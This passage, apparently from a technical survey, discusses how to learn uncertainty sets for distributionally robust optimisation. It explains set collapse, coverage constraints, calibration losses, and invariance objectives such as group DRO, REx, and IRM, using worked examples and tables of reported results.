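Profile inference, metric learning and graph-based methods each choose the uncertainty set by their own criterion, before or separately from training the final model. They are therefore stable and need little compute, and none of their criteria rewards a set merely for being small. Their weakness is that these criteria are proxies. Neither the metric-learning step nor graph centrality measures how the robust model performs after a shift, which is the real goal.

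Joint learning can optimise for that performance directly. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) does this by using hypergradients to shape a transport set. Joint learning makes most sense when the set has too many parameters for a grid search and the data contain a real example of the kind of shift one expects. Learning one weight per covariate from several environments fits that description best. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation.

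| Situation | What to adjust | Free parameters | How to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, small sample, no shift expected | Radius | 1 | Profile inference or cross-validation |
| Several environments, unclear which variables shift | One weight per covariate, with the scale fixed | $d$ | Joint learning |
| Many environments, variables that shift together | Full matrix | $d(d+1)/2$ | Joint learning with strong regularisation |
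| Earlier models from related populations | Multipliers on given directions, and the radius | $m+1$ | Cross-validation for the multipliers, profile inference for the radius |
| Labelled groups, few validation examples in the rarest | One radius scaled by group size | 1 | Cross-validation |
| Labelled groups, many validation examples in each | One radius per group | $G$ | Joint learning, checked against a single radius |
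| Long record in which the amount of shift is predictable | Radius as a function of context | One more than the context variables, or a network | Joint learning |
| Many related environments, with the target likely to lie among them | Prior weights from a graph | $m$ | Graph built before training |

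## Choosing an outer objective that keeps the set from shrinking to nothing

Learning the set together with the model requires an outer objective $R$ that separates good sets from bad ones. Using only the worst-case loss, which robust training already minimises, leads to set collapse, in which the algorithm ends with a set too small to give any protection.

### Why the worst-case loss favours the smallest set

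For a set with parameters $s$, let

$$V(s) = \min_\theta \; \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U(s)} \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

be the worst-case loss after training. Set collapse follows in three lines:

1. If $\mathcal U(s)\subseteq\mathcal U(s')$, then for every $\theta$ the supremum over $\mathcal U(s)$ is at most the supremum over $\mathcal U(s')$, because the adversary has fewer distributions to choose from.
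2. The inequality holds at every $\theta$, so it survives minimisation over $\theta$, and $V(s)\le V(s')$.
3. If one of the allowed sets lies inside all the others, that set minimises $V$.

If the radius $\rho$ is learned, the set can shrink to $\rho=0$, where it contains only the training distribution and robust training becomes ordinary training. If the radius is fixed and the covariate weights are learned, the same happens as all the weights grow without bound. In linear regression, this shows in the penalty $\rho\sqrt{\sum_j\theta_j^2/w_j}$, which falls whenever $\rho$ falls or the weight of a variable with a nonzero coefficient rises.

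Replacing $V$ with the average training loss doesn't help, because ordinary training already minimises that average and so no set can do better than $\rho=0$. A workable method has to restrict which sets can be chosen, or include a term in $R$ that can get worse as the set shrinks.

### Fixing the scale of the weights

With the radius fixed and the smallest weight held at 1, an algorithm cannot raise all the weights together, but it can still raise all except one.

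Suppose a linear model has three inputs with coefficients 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so the third input is irrelevant. With all weights at 1, the penalty is $\rho\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=\rho$. Raising the first two weights to 100 and leaving the third at 1 reduces the penalty to $0.1\rho$, and raising them to a million reduces it to $0.001\rho$. The adversary can still move the third input as far as before, but this doesn't change the model's prediction. As the first two weights grow without bound, the penalty goes to zero and the method reduces to ordinary training.

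In real data, the useless coefficient is rarely exactly zero. The limit is then ordinary training with a penalty $\rho|\theta_3|$ on that coefficient, which differs little from ordinary training alone. Among twenty covariates, usually at least one is unnecessary.

Fixing the sum of the weights works better, at least on paper. If the $d$ weights must add up to $d$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

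$$\min_{w}\; \rho\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{\theta_j^2}{w_j}} \;=\; \frac{\rho}{\sqrt d}\sum_j|\theta_j| ,$$

with each weight proportional to the size of its coefficient. The penalty no longer vanishes. In the example it is $0.81\rho$, and the whole exercise of learning the weights has turned into a lasso. The weights it chooses are also odd for a robust method, since the input with the largest coefficient gets the highest price. The adversary has the least freedom exactly where a shift would do the most damage.

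Under either normalisation, the worst-case loss still decides the shape of the set, and it prefers sets that extend only in harmless directions.

### Held-out data

The outer objective can instead be the trained model's average loss on held-out examples. Shrinking the set can raise this loss, because ordinary training may overfit, so the three-line argument no longer applies. When only a single radius is learned, this is just cross-validation, which accounts for sampling error but not for distribution shift if all the data come from one source.

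If an algorithm adjusts many parameters against the same held-out examples, it gradually fits those examples too, and they stop being a fair test.

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, address this overfitting for a related kind of set, one that contains possible outcomes instead of distributions. They start from a forecast of the outcome and then proceed as follows:

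1. Give each candidate outcome a score, the largest of $K$ linear functions of its distance from the forecast. The outcomes with scores up to a limit $r$ form a region with at most $K$ flat faces.
2. Learn the faces by minimising the worst-case loss of the resulting decision. Each time the faces change, reset $r$ so that the region still contains the required share of the data, say 90%.
3. Freeze the faces and compute $r$ once more on fresh data. With 99 fresh examples and a 90% target, $r$ is the 90th smallest score.

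Step 2 guards against collapse because $r$ grows whenever the faces cut off too many outcomes. But the faces adapt to the examples at hand, so the region contains 90% of those outcomes and a smaller share of new ones. Step 3 corrects this with the faces frozen, so that a new outcome falls inside the region with probability at least 90%, whatever the distribution.

The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information, as with independent draws from one source. It therefore doesn't apply to a patient from another hospital. Still, learning the weights on one part of the data and setting the radius on another takes little extra work, and this precaution seems sensible for a transport set as well.

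### A coverage constraint

Ohnemus and colleagues keep the worst-case loss as the outer objective and restrict the sets instead. Among all sets that contain the true distribution $P$ with high probability, they look for the one with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_M \; V(M) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(W_M(P,\hat P_n)\le\rho\big)\ge 1-\beta .$$

Here $M$ is a full matrix in the transport cost, $W_M$ is the resulting distance, and the probability is over the random draw of the training sample. When the set meets the constraint, $V(M)$ is a certified upper bound on the true expected loss, and the lowest such bound is the most useful.

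Nobody knows $P$, so Ohnemus and colleagues estimate the probability with the bootstrap, which treats the training sample as if it were the whole population. The algorithm runs like this:

1. Draw $B$ new samples of the original size from the training data, with replacement.
2. Using the identity matrix for $M$, compute the distance from each resample to the training data. Take the $1-\beta$ quantile of these distances as the radius $\rho$, and keep it from then on.
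3. Solve the robust problem for the current $M$ and differentiate its solution, which they do by writing it as a conic program.
4. Recompute the $B$ distances under the current $M$, and add a penalty if too many exceed $\rho$.
5. Take a gradient step on $M$ and return to step 3.

Counting the resamples outside the ball gives a step function, which has no useful gradient. They replace it with a smooth count and penalise the excess:

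$$\kappa\,\max\{0,e(M)\}^2,\qquad e(M)=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^{B}\sigma\!\left(\eta\left[\frac{W_M(\hat P_n,\hat P^{(k)})}{\rho}-1\right]\right)-\beta ,$$

where $\hat P^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th resample and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. With their value $\eta=100$, a resample exactly on the boundary counts as one half, and one that lies 5% beyond it counts as 0.99. In their examples with $B=20$ and $\beta=0.1$, about two resamples may lie outside.

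The penalty is soft. With their coefficient $\kappa=10$, having three of the twenty resamples outside the ball adds only 0.025 to the objective, while having all twenty outside adds 8.1. Because the penalty has zero slope at the limit, the optimum will usually exceed the limit a little whenever that lowers the worst-case loss. The resulting drop in coverage depends on the units of the loss.

The constraint closes the irrelevant-covariate loophole. Resamples differ from the training data in every variable, so raising the weight on any variable pushes them further away, and the algorithm has to lower the weight on another to bring them back. This is similar to fixing the sum of the weights after multiplying each by the sampling variation of its variable. The learned set is wide in directions that hardly affect the loss and narrow in directions that affect it more.

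#### The experiments

The main experiment chooses a portfolio. The loss is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). To simplify the resampling, Ohnemus and colleagues restrict the ball to Gaussian distributions, so only means and covariances have to be resampled. For portfolio shares $\theta$, the worst-case loss is then

$$-\hat\mu^\top\theta + a\sqrt{\theta^\top\hat\Sigma\,\theta} + \rho\sqrt{1+a^2}\,\sqrt{\theta^\top M^{-1}\theta},$$

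where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the estimated mean and covariance of the returns, $a$ is a constant set by the 5% level, and $\rho$ is measured in distance, not squared distance. The matrix appears only in the last term. Multiplying $M$ by 100 cuts that term to a tenth, so without a constraint the optimisation would simply let $M$ grow.

In an example with two assets and 30 observations, the worst-case CVaR and the true CVaR both fell as the algorithm adjusted the matrix. Ohnemus and colleagues then drew 50 Gaussian distributions over three assets and 10 datasets from each. Both measures improved on average, and they improved more for smaller samples. The learned sets still contained the true distribution with high probability.

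The paper repeats the runs with $\kappa=0$, which removes the constraint. The sets then shrank much further, in some cases so far that they excluded the true distribution. This set collapse is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone designing an outer objective.

The second experiment fits a linear regression with absolute error. In the illustrated case, 20 observations come from a line with slope 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, which is about as far as the signal gets from zero. Worst-case and true error both fell during learning in this case, and also on average across 10 distributions with 10 datasets each.

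These improvements are relative to the starting ball, which extends equally in all directions and has a radius chosen for coverage. Such balls tend to be pessimistic, so a smaller one might also have lowered the true loss. We therefore can't tell from these results how much better a learned shape is than a ball whose radius is tuned by cross-validation.

#### Coverage without a proof

Ohnemus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for the coverage constraint. They enforce it heuristically and leave open how the true coverage depends on the sample size and the number of resamples. Their 2025 abstract described the resulting decisions as less conservative "yet distributionally robust". The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning accordingly describes the same method's robustness as "enforced via data-driven bootstrapping".

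The bootstrap probably underestimates the distance to the true distribution when the set is not restricted to Gaussians. A resample leaves out about 37% of the training examples, so turning it into the training data moves about 37% of the probability, whereas turning the training data into a continuous true distribution moves all of it. In high dimensions, a new point is about as far from the nearest training point as training points are from one another. With plain distance as the cost, the bootstrap distance could then be little more than a third of the true one.

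The matrix is also fitted to the same resamples used to measure its coverage. A matrix over three assets has six free entries, so fitting it to twenty resamples may allow some overfitting. Chen and colleagues recompute the radius on independent data, which would address the reuse but wouldn't correct the bias of the bootstrap itself.

### A radius that grows with the weights

For robust control, there is a coverage guarantee with a proof. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning*, consider a linear system under random disturbances, with a controller that guards against a ball of disturbance distributions. Their transport distance between two disturbances $z$ and $z'$ is built from $\|\Lambda(z-z')\|$, where $\Lambda$ is a positive definite matrix to be learned. They tie the radius to it:

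$$\rho(\Lambda)=\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)\,\rho_0 ,$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)$ is the largest singular value and $\rho_0$ is the radius that an ordinary ball would need.

Multiplying a vector by $\Lambda$ multiplies its length by at most $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)$, so the learned distance between two distributions is at most $\sigma_{\max}(\Lambda)$ times the ordinary distance. Every distribution within $\rho_0$ of the data under the ordinary distance is therefore within $\rho(\Lambda)$ under the learned one. This means the learned set contains the whole ordinary ball, including the true distribution if the ball contains it.

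This guarantee still holds when $\Lambda$ is learned from the same data, so neither a bootstrap nor a fresh sample is needed. The guarantee relies on the ordinary ball containing the true distribution. Whether it does is unaffected by $\Lambda$, so the guarantee covers every matrix the algorithm could pick. Scaling $\Lambda$ up or down leaves the set unchanged, because the radius scales with it.

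In terms of covariate weights, the rule is equivalent to fixing the radius at $\rho_0$ and the *largest* weight at 1, which gives the set a minimum size. Fixing the smallest weight at 1 would only limit how large the set can get, and the set could still shrink without limit in every direction except that covariate's.

By the subset argument, a learned set that contains the ordinary ball cannot have a lower worst-case loss than the ball itself. If the outer objective were the worst-case loss, the method would return the ordinary ball and learn nothing. Wu and colleagues instead use the average cost of simulated ten-step runs from random starting states, with a constraint on how badly these runs may violate the safety limits.

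Their numerical example has two state variables and ten recorded disturbance sequences of five steps each. They compared three controllers on new disturbances:

| Uncertainty set | Average cost | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball | 862.8 | 8% |
| Matrix learned from one starting state | 84.87 | 7.8% |
| Matrix learned from a range of starting states | 46.24 | 7.8% |

A nearly nineteenfold reduction in cost with no increase in violations is surprising for a method that only enlarges the set. The cost function may partly explain it. The cost is the absolute value of one weighted sum of all states and inputs over the run, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Training may tune the matrix to bring this sum close to zero, which would have little to do with robustness. The gain from training on many starting states instead of one is easier to interpret, because it is the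 usual benefit of not fitting a single case.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice than it sounds. It assumes that large disturbances are very rare, it contains constants that the theorem doesn't specify, and $\rho_0$ has to cover a distribution in ten dimensions. With ten recorded sequences, the radius needed for high coverage would probably be enormous.

### A calibration loss and a size term

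When the radius depends on context, a single coverage constraint for the whole dataset isn't enough, because the radius can satisfy it on average and still be wrong in particular contexts. Guo adds a term to the outer objective that judges the radius case by case. A neural network predicts a small set of scenarios for the next day's stock returns and a radius $\rho$ around them. After the day is over, one can compute the forecast error $e$, the standardised distance between the actual returns and the predicted mean. The pinball loss then compares the two:

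$$\ell_\tau(e,\rho)=\big(\tau-\mathbf 1\{e\le\rho\}\big)(e-\rho).$$

With $\tau=0.9$, a radius that falls short of the error by one unit adds 0.9 to the loss, and a radius that exceeds it by one unit adds 0.1. The slope of the expected loss in $\rho$ is $\Pr(e\le\rho)-\tau$, so the expected loss is lowest when the radius is at least as large as the error 90% of the time. A radius of zero would have a very high loss, so this term counteracts collapse.

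The calibration loss is only one of five terms. The others measure the quality of the portfolio, the quality of the forecast, the average radius, and how much the radius jumps from day to day. The size term, which penalises a large average radius, is a safeguard against the opposite failure, a set that grows to cover everything. It works against calibration. If the size term has weight $b$ relative to the calibration loss, and we ignore the other terms, the slope is zero at

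$$\Pr(e\le\rho)=\tau-b .$$

With $b=0.1$, the effective target drops from 90% to 80%. A size term therefore needs a small weight, and on its own it would cause the collapse that the other safeguards prevent.

Guo tested the method on 20 large American stocks from January 2018 to June 2026, with 1,129 days for training, 410 for validation and 515 for testing. The most informative baseline uses the same scenario forecasts with one fixed radius, chosen on the validation data. The Sharpe ratio in the table measures return per unit of volatility, and coverage is the share of test days on which the error stayed within the radius.

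| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Average radius | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.9% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Forecast without robustness | −25.2% | −0.74 | – | – |
| Ball around past returns | 4.6% | 0.37 | 7.9 | – |
| Forecast with fixed radius | 27.5% | 1.34 | 35.4 | – |
| Forecast with learned radius | 26.3% | 1.30 | 24.3 | 75.5% |
| Learned, without calibration loss | −10.6% | −0.32 | 1.0 | 0% |
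| Learned, without tuning on portfolio loss | 26.2% | 1.30 | 24.2 | 75.0% |
| Learned, without size term | 26.3% | 1.30 | 24.4 | 75.3% |

Robustness matters a great deal here, but learning the radius instead of fixing it makes little difference. The fixed radius did slightly better on return and Sharpe ratio. The learned one did slightly better in the worst month (−7.0% against −7.1%) and on the average loss of the worst 5% of days (2.64% against 2.66%). It also had higher returns than the fixed radius during market drawdowns and lower returns when the predicted radius was small. These results come from one split of the data, as Guo notes, and differences of this size could easily be noise.

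In the ablation without the calibration loss, the radius fell to 1, the set never contained the next day's returns, and the portfolio lost money. Removing the tuning on portfolio loss changed almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from calibrating the radius to forecast errors, which doesn't require bilevel optimisation.

Coverage fell well short of the 90% target. Guo attributes this to the size term and to selecting models by portfolio performance. The size term can't be the main cause, since coverage was just as low without it. A change in the market between the calibration and test periods seems at least as plausible an explanation, and a calibration loss fitted to past data cannot correct for such a change.

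The pinball loss also calibrates the radius to cover a single day's returns, even though the ball is a set of distributions. Suppose a forecast correctly predicts a standard normal distribution for one stock. The true distribution then lies at distance zero from the forecast, but the radius must be 1.64 to cover 90% of single outcomes. This calibration prevents collapse because the radius stays positive however good the forecast becomes, but the size of the ball then reflects the ordinary variability of returns, not uncertainty about their distribution.

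### Sampling error and new environments

Whether coverage is the right safeguard depends on the purpose of the set. If the set is meant to guard against sampling error, coverage is enough, because the sample comes from a single true distribution and the set only needs to contain that distribution.

Full coverage is then even more than necessary. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, point out that a distribution affects robust training only through the expected losses it produces. They define the set directly by these losses, as all distributions $Q$ (with a bound on their second moment) that satisfy

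$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\le\rho\quad\text{for every }\theta .$$

The bound must hold for all $\theta$ at once, because training fits $\theta$ to the same sample. The required radius then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and this rate does not depend on the number of variables.

The same definition also limits the set's effect, because the worst-case loss of any model exceeds its average training loss by at most $\rho$. The robust model's average training loss can therefore be at most $\rho$ above the lowest attainable, and as data accumulate, the method approaches ordinary training. This is suitable for handling sampling error, but not for preparing a model for use at another hospital.

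An uncertainty set meant for new conditions needs a part that does not shrink with more data of the same kind. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) gives an example in which demand depends on the price, but the seller has sales records only for the prices already tried. The radius in the paper's coverage theorem is the sum of a term for sampling error and a term proportional to the largest distance between an allowed price and the nearest tried one. If the seller may charge between 10 and 30 and has tried 10, 20 and 30, that distance is 5, however many more sales are recorded at those prices. Trying 15 and 25 as well reduces it to 2.5.

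Unlike with prices, there is usually no scale for measuring how far a new hospital lies from the old ones, and there are few hospitals. Suppose we treat each hospital as one exchangeable draw, measure its shift from a common reference exactly, and set the radius to the largest shift among three hospitals. A fourth hospital then falls inside the set with 75% probability. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine hospitals, however many patients each one has.

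Some groups may also shift more than others, for instance after a policy change, which is one reason Jung and colleagues learn a separate set size for each group.

The shape of the set is a bigger problem than its size. Suppose a model relies on image brightness, and the next hospital has a different scanner. Bootstrap resamples from the first hospital don't reflect this change, only the small variation in brightness between samples of the same patients. Because the loss is sensitive to brightness, minimising the worst-case loss under a coverage constraint tends to restrict brightness changes more tightly and widen the set elsewhere. The resulting set satisfies the constraint and has not collapsed, but it protects the model against the new scanner less than an ordinary ball of the same radius would.

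To learn how much the uncertainty set should let brightness vary, we need an outer objective that gets worse when the model depends on brightness. One candidate is the difference in loss between training environments, since a model that relies on an unstable variable tends to do well in some environments and badly in others.

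## Loss gaps between environments as the training signal

For training data from $m$ environments, let $L_e(\theta)$ be the model's average loss in environment $e$. An outer objective that penalises unequal losses is

$$R(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_e L_e(\theta)+\alpha\max_{e,e'}\big(L_e(\theta)-L_{e'}(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards accuracy and counts every environment equally, whatever its size. The second term contains the cross-environment loss gap, which is zero only if the model has the same loss in every environment, and $\alpha$ sets how much accuracy to give up to close that gap. *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses this objective to learn covariate weights. Shrinking the uncertainty set automatically lowers the worst-case loss but doesn't necessarily lower $R$, because $R$ is computed on the unperturbed recorded data.

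A large loss gap between environments is a reasonable sign that the model relies on something unstable. But gaps also have other causes, and some bad models have no gap.

### What the related signals reward

Group DRO minimises the largest environment loss, $\max_e L_e$. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to neural networks. $R$ is closely related to this objective. It gives the highest loss a weight of $1/m+\alpha$, the lowest a weight of $1/m-\alpha$, and every other loss $1/m$. With two environments and $\alpha=1/2$, it is exactly group DRO. When $\alpha$ exceeds $1/m$, the lowest loss has a negative weight, so $R$, unlike the group DRO objective, falls when the model gets worse in its best environment.

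*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) centres on negative weights. Its minimax version, MM-REx, takes the worst weighted sum of the losses, where the weights add up to one and each is at least $q_{\min}$, which can be negative. With two environments, this equals $R$ with $q_{\min}=1/2-\alpha$. Suppose a variable is related to the outcome with strength 1 in one environment and −0.5 in the other. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 then describe an imaginary environment with an average strength of −1.25, which is outside the range in the data. This environment may contain negative probabilities, so it might not be able to exist.

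Krueger and colleagues found a variance penalty simpler and more stable. This version, V-REx, minimises (up to a rescaling of $\beta$)

$$\frac1m\sum_e L_e(\theta)+\beta\operatorname{Var}_e\big(L_e(\theta)\big).$$

The variance is flat where the losses are equal, so V-REx always leaves a small gap if that improves the average. $R$ has a kink there, so a finite $\alpha$ can make the gap exactly zero. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) replaces the variance with its square root. With two environments, this is half the gap, which equals $R$ up to a constant factor.

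Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) asks for something else. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for a representation of the inputs on which one and the same final predictor is optimal in every environment. This is also a bilevel problem, because each environment adds an inner optimisation. Their practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the predictions by a number $t$ and penalises the slope of each loss at $t=1$. For a linear model it minimises

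$$\frac1m\sum_e\left[L_e(\theta)+\gamma\left(\frac{d}{dt}L_e(t\theta)\Big|_{t=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The penalty is zero if no rescaling of the predictions would lower the loss in any environment. The losses may still differ between environments, so IRM can make no correction for a noisy environment where $R$ and V-REx would.

### A two-environment example

Let $s$ have variance 1, let $y=s+$ noise of variance 0.5, and let $v=a\,y+$ noise of variance 0.5. All variables have mean zero. The strength $a$ is 1 in 90% of the data and −0.5 in the remaining 10%. One can think of $s$ as a stable clinical measurement and of $v$ as a treatment record, which reflects the outcome $y$ in a way that depends on local practice. The model predicts $\theta_s s+\theta_v v$, and its expected squared error in an environment with strength $a$ is

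$$L_a(\theta)=(1-\theta_s-a\theta_v)^2+\tfrac12(1-a\theta_v)^2+\tfrac12\theta_v^2 .$$

Over the pooled data, $a$ averages 0.85 and $a^2$ averages 0.925. Least squares therefore solves $\theta_s+0.85\,\theta_v=1$ and $0.85\,\theta_s+1.8875\,\theta_v=1.275$.

The last two rows of the table add the penalty $10\,(\theta_s^2/w_s^2+\theta_v^2/w_v^2)$ to the pooled loss. This penalty is a simple stand-in for robust training with covariate weights, with the weights placed inside the square. "Equal weights" means $w_s=w_v=1$, and "$s$ protected" means that $w_s$ is so large that the penalty on $\theta_s$ is negligible.

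| Predictor | $\theta_s$ | $\theta_v$ | Loss, $a=1$ | Loss, $a=-0.5$ | Gap | $R$ ($\alpha=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.38 |
| Equally weighted environments | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Stable predictor | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Zero predictor | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Penalty, equal weights | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 0.42 | 1.70 |
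| Penalty, $s$ protected | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The equal-weight penalty shrinks both coefficients and does worse on $R$ than predicting zero. Protecting $s$ removes most of the reliance on $v$ and keeps nearly all of the useful signal. Selecting the penalty by $R$ therefore prevents set collapse in this example. Selecting it by the penalised training loss would favour no penalty over protecting $s$, because that loss is 0.34 with no penalty and 0.48 with $s$ protected.

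The gap term accounts for only part of the improvement. Most of it comes from giving the small environment as much weight as the large one. With $\alpha=0$, $R$ is the average of the two environment losses, and minimising it over all penalties of this form already gives one that leaves $\theta_v$ at 0.07. Plain reweighting also weights the environments equally but needs no uncertainty set, so it is an obvious baseline for later tests.

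Minimising each signal directly over $\theta$ gives nearly the same result here. The stable predictor minimises $R$ exactly for any $\alpha$ of at least 1/6, while the V-REx minimiser only approaches it as $\beta$ grows. Group DRO also picks the stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues explain why by showing that, under mild conditions, a minimiser of the largest loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses. Here the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, which make the average of $a$ zero, so $v$ carries no information. This is possible only because $a$ changes sign between the environments.

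The IRM penalty is zero at four predictors: the zero predictor, the stable one, and two that use $v$, at about (0.58, 0.44) and (0.86, −0.31). The two that use $v$ each have an average loss of 0.75 over the two environments, while the stable predictor has 0.50, so IRM selects the stable one. If we weight the environments by size instead, IRM selects (0.58, 0.44), which has a loss of 0.35 and relies on $v$ even more than pooled least squares does.

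### Equal losses without stability

A model can have a zero gap and still predict poorly, as the zero predictor does. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a regression on no inputs is invariant but predicts poorly. In $R$, only the average loss guards against such models, and a large $\alpha$ reduces its influence. In the example, the zero predictor has a lower $R$ than pooled least squares once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.17. A method that learned a single radius, with equal weights, would then choose the largest radius available and end in complete over-pessimism.

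A model can also use the unstable variable and still have no gap. In the example, the predictor (1.45, 0.13) has a loss of 0.72 in both environments, which is worse than the stable predictor's 0.50, so it is not selected under $R$. But this depends on the environments. Suppose the second one has $a=0.5$ instead of −0.5, so that local practice differs only in degree. The table shows which predictor each objective then selects, with the two environments weighted equally, and how that predictor performs if $a$ later turns out to be −0.5.

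| Objective | $\theta_s$ | $\theta_v$ | Loss, $a=1$ | Loss, $a=0.5$ | Loss, $a=-0.5$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| Group DRO | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| $R$ with $\alpha=1$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| $R$ or V-REx, very strong penalty | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| IRM, very strong penalty | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

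Requiring equal losses across environments makes the model rely more on $v$, and it does slightly worse on the unseen environment than a model trained the ordinary way. No value of $\alpha$ fixes this, because the predictor in the fourth row has no loss gap and a lower loss than the stable predictor. IRM finds the stable predictor.

The formula for the loss explains the failure. As a function of $a$, it is

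$$L_a(\theta)=\tfrac32\theta_v^2\,a^2-\theta_v(3-2\theta_s)\,a+\text{a constant}.$$

A parabola can take the same value at two points but not at three, so equal losses would force $\theta_v=0$ if we added a third environment with any other value of $a$. Krueger and colleagues use the same argument to prove that, in a linear model, equal losses identify the causes of $y$ if the data contain three distinct interventions on every input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a related result for linear models whose label noise is the same in every environment. Among predictors with equal losses, the one with the lowest loss is the causal predictor, provided the environments vary enough to rule out every other solution, which $a=1$ and $a=0.5$ alone do not.

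Adding environments helps only if the unstable variable behaves differently across them. Ten hospitals that share a treatment protocol all have the same value of $a$, so $v$ looks as stable as $s$.

### Environments with unequal noise

Some environments are harder to predict than others. In the earlier example with $a=1$ and $a=-0.5$, if the label noise in the large environment has variance 1 instead of 0.5, the stable predictor has losses of 1.0 and 0.5. This gap of 0.5 comes from noise that no model can predict from $s$, so a good model should not close it.

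Among all models that penalised training can return, $R$ with $\alpha=1$ now selects about (0.84, 0.19) instead of the stable predictor. This model has a loss of 0.68 in both environments. It uses $v$ to recover some of the noise in the large environment, which is possible because $v$ is generated after $y$ and contains information about it, but this raises its loss in the other environment. In a later environment with $a=-2$ and label noise of 0.5, its loss would be 1.25, compared with 0.50 for the stable predictor.

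Krueger and colleagues report that their method does poorly on synthetic tasks in which the label noise differs by environment, while IRM succeeds. They explain that equalising losses across environments doesn't distinguish a poorly fitting model from inherently noisy data, so it can make predictions equally bad in every environment.

One remedy is to subtract a baseline $r_e$ from each environment's loss before comparing the losses. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss such baselines for worst-environment training, including the variance of $y$ in each environment. In the example these variances are 2.0 and 1.5, so both adjusted losses of the stable predictor are −1. The false gap disappears, and $R$ with $\alpha=1$ selects the stable predictor again. But the variance of $y$ also depends on the variance of $s$. If the noise were equal and $s$ varied twice as much in one environment, this baseline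 would create a gap where there was none. Choosing a baseline therefore requires knowing, at least roughly, why one environment is harder than another.

### Estimating the gap from a sample

The losses so far have been exact, but with finite data the largest of many noisy gaps is biased upwards. The stable predictor, for example, has a true gap of zero when the noise is equal across environments. Its squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.71, so their average over 100 examples has a standard error of 0.071. If these averages are roughly normal, the expected gap between the highest and the lowest is 0.08 for two environments (1.13 standard errors), 0.22 for ten (3.08) and 0.26 for twenty (3.73). With ten environments, the stable predictor's measured gap is therefore larger on average than the equally weighted predictor's true gap of 0.13.

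The bias is harmful mainly because it differs between models, growing with the spread of a model's errors. For the zero predictor the spread is three times as large, and ten environments of 100 examples give an average false gap of 0.65. The variance penalty has a milder version of the problem. Sampling noise adds about 0.005 to the expected sample variance of the stable predictor's losses, however many environments there are, which one can estimate and subtract. A simple check for the gap is to shuffle the examples' environment labels many times and see how large a gap arises by chance.

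Large networks have the opposite problem, because they can fit the training data perfectly. All training losses are then close to zero, and so are the gap, the variance and the largest loss. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a network trained to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where the rare group was blond men. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both classified at least 99.9% of the worst training group correctly, but only 41.1% of the worst test group. A much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters kept the networks from fitting perfectly. Group DRO then reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst test group and 93.5% on average, while ordinary training reached 37.8% and 95.8%.

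Small groups overfit more than large ones, even with regularisation. On a dataset of birds against changed backgrounds, training and test accuracy differed by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, where $C$ is a constant to tune. For a learned uncertainty set, computing $R$ on held-out examples from each environment seems safer, though small environments will have few examples to spare.

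### Published failures of invariance penalties

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct counterexample to IRM. It reduces a standard test problem, handwritten digits with misleading colours, to two binary inputs, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. Colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, and 90% in the test environment.

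In the limit of a strong penalty, IRMv1 selects a predictor that depends on colour more than the one from ordinary training does. Its test loss (half the squared error) is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the predictor that uses only shape. As in the example above, the penalty is zero at two predictors that use colour, and one of them has the lowest training loss. More environments of the same kind don't help if colour disagrees less than 28% of the time in all of them.

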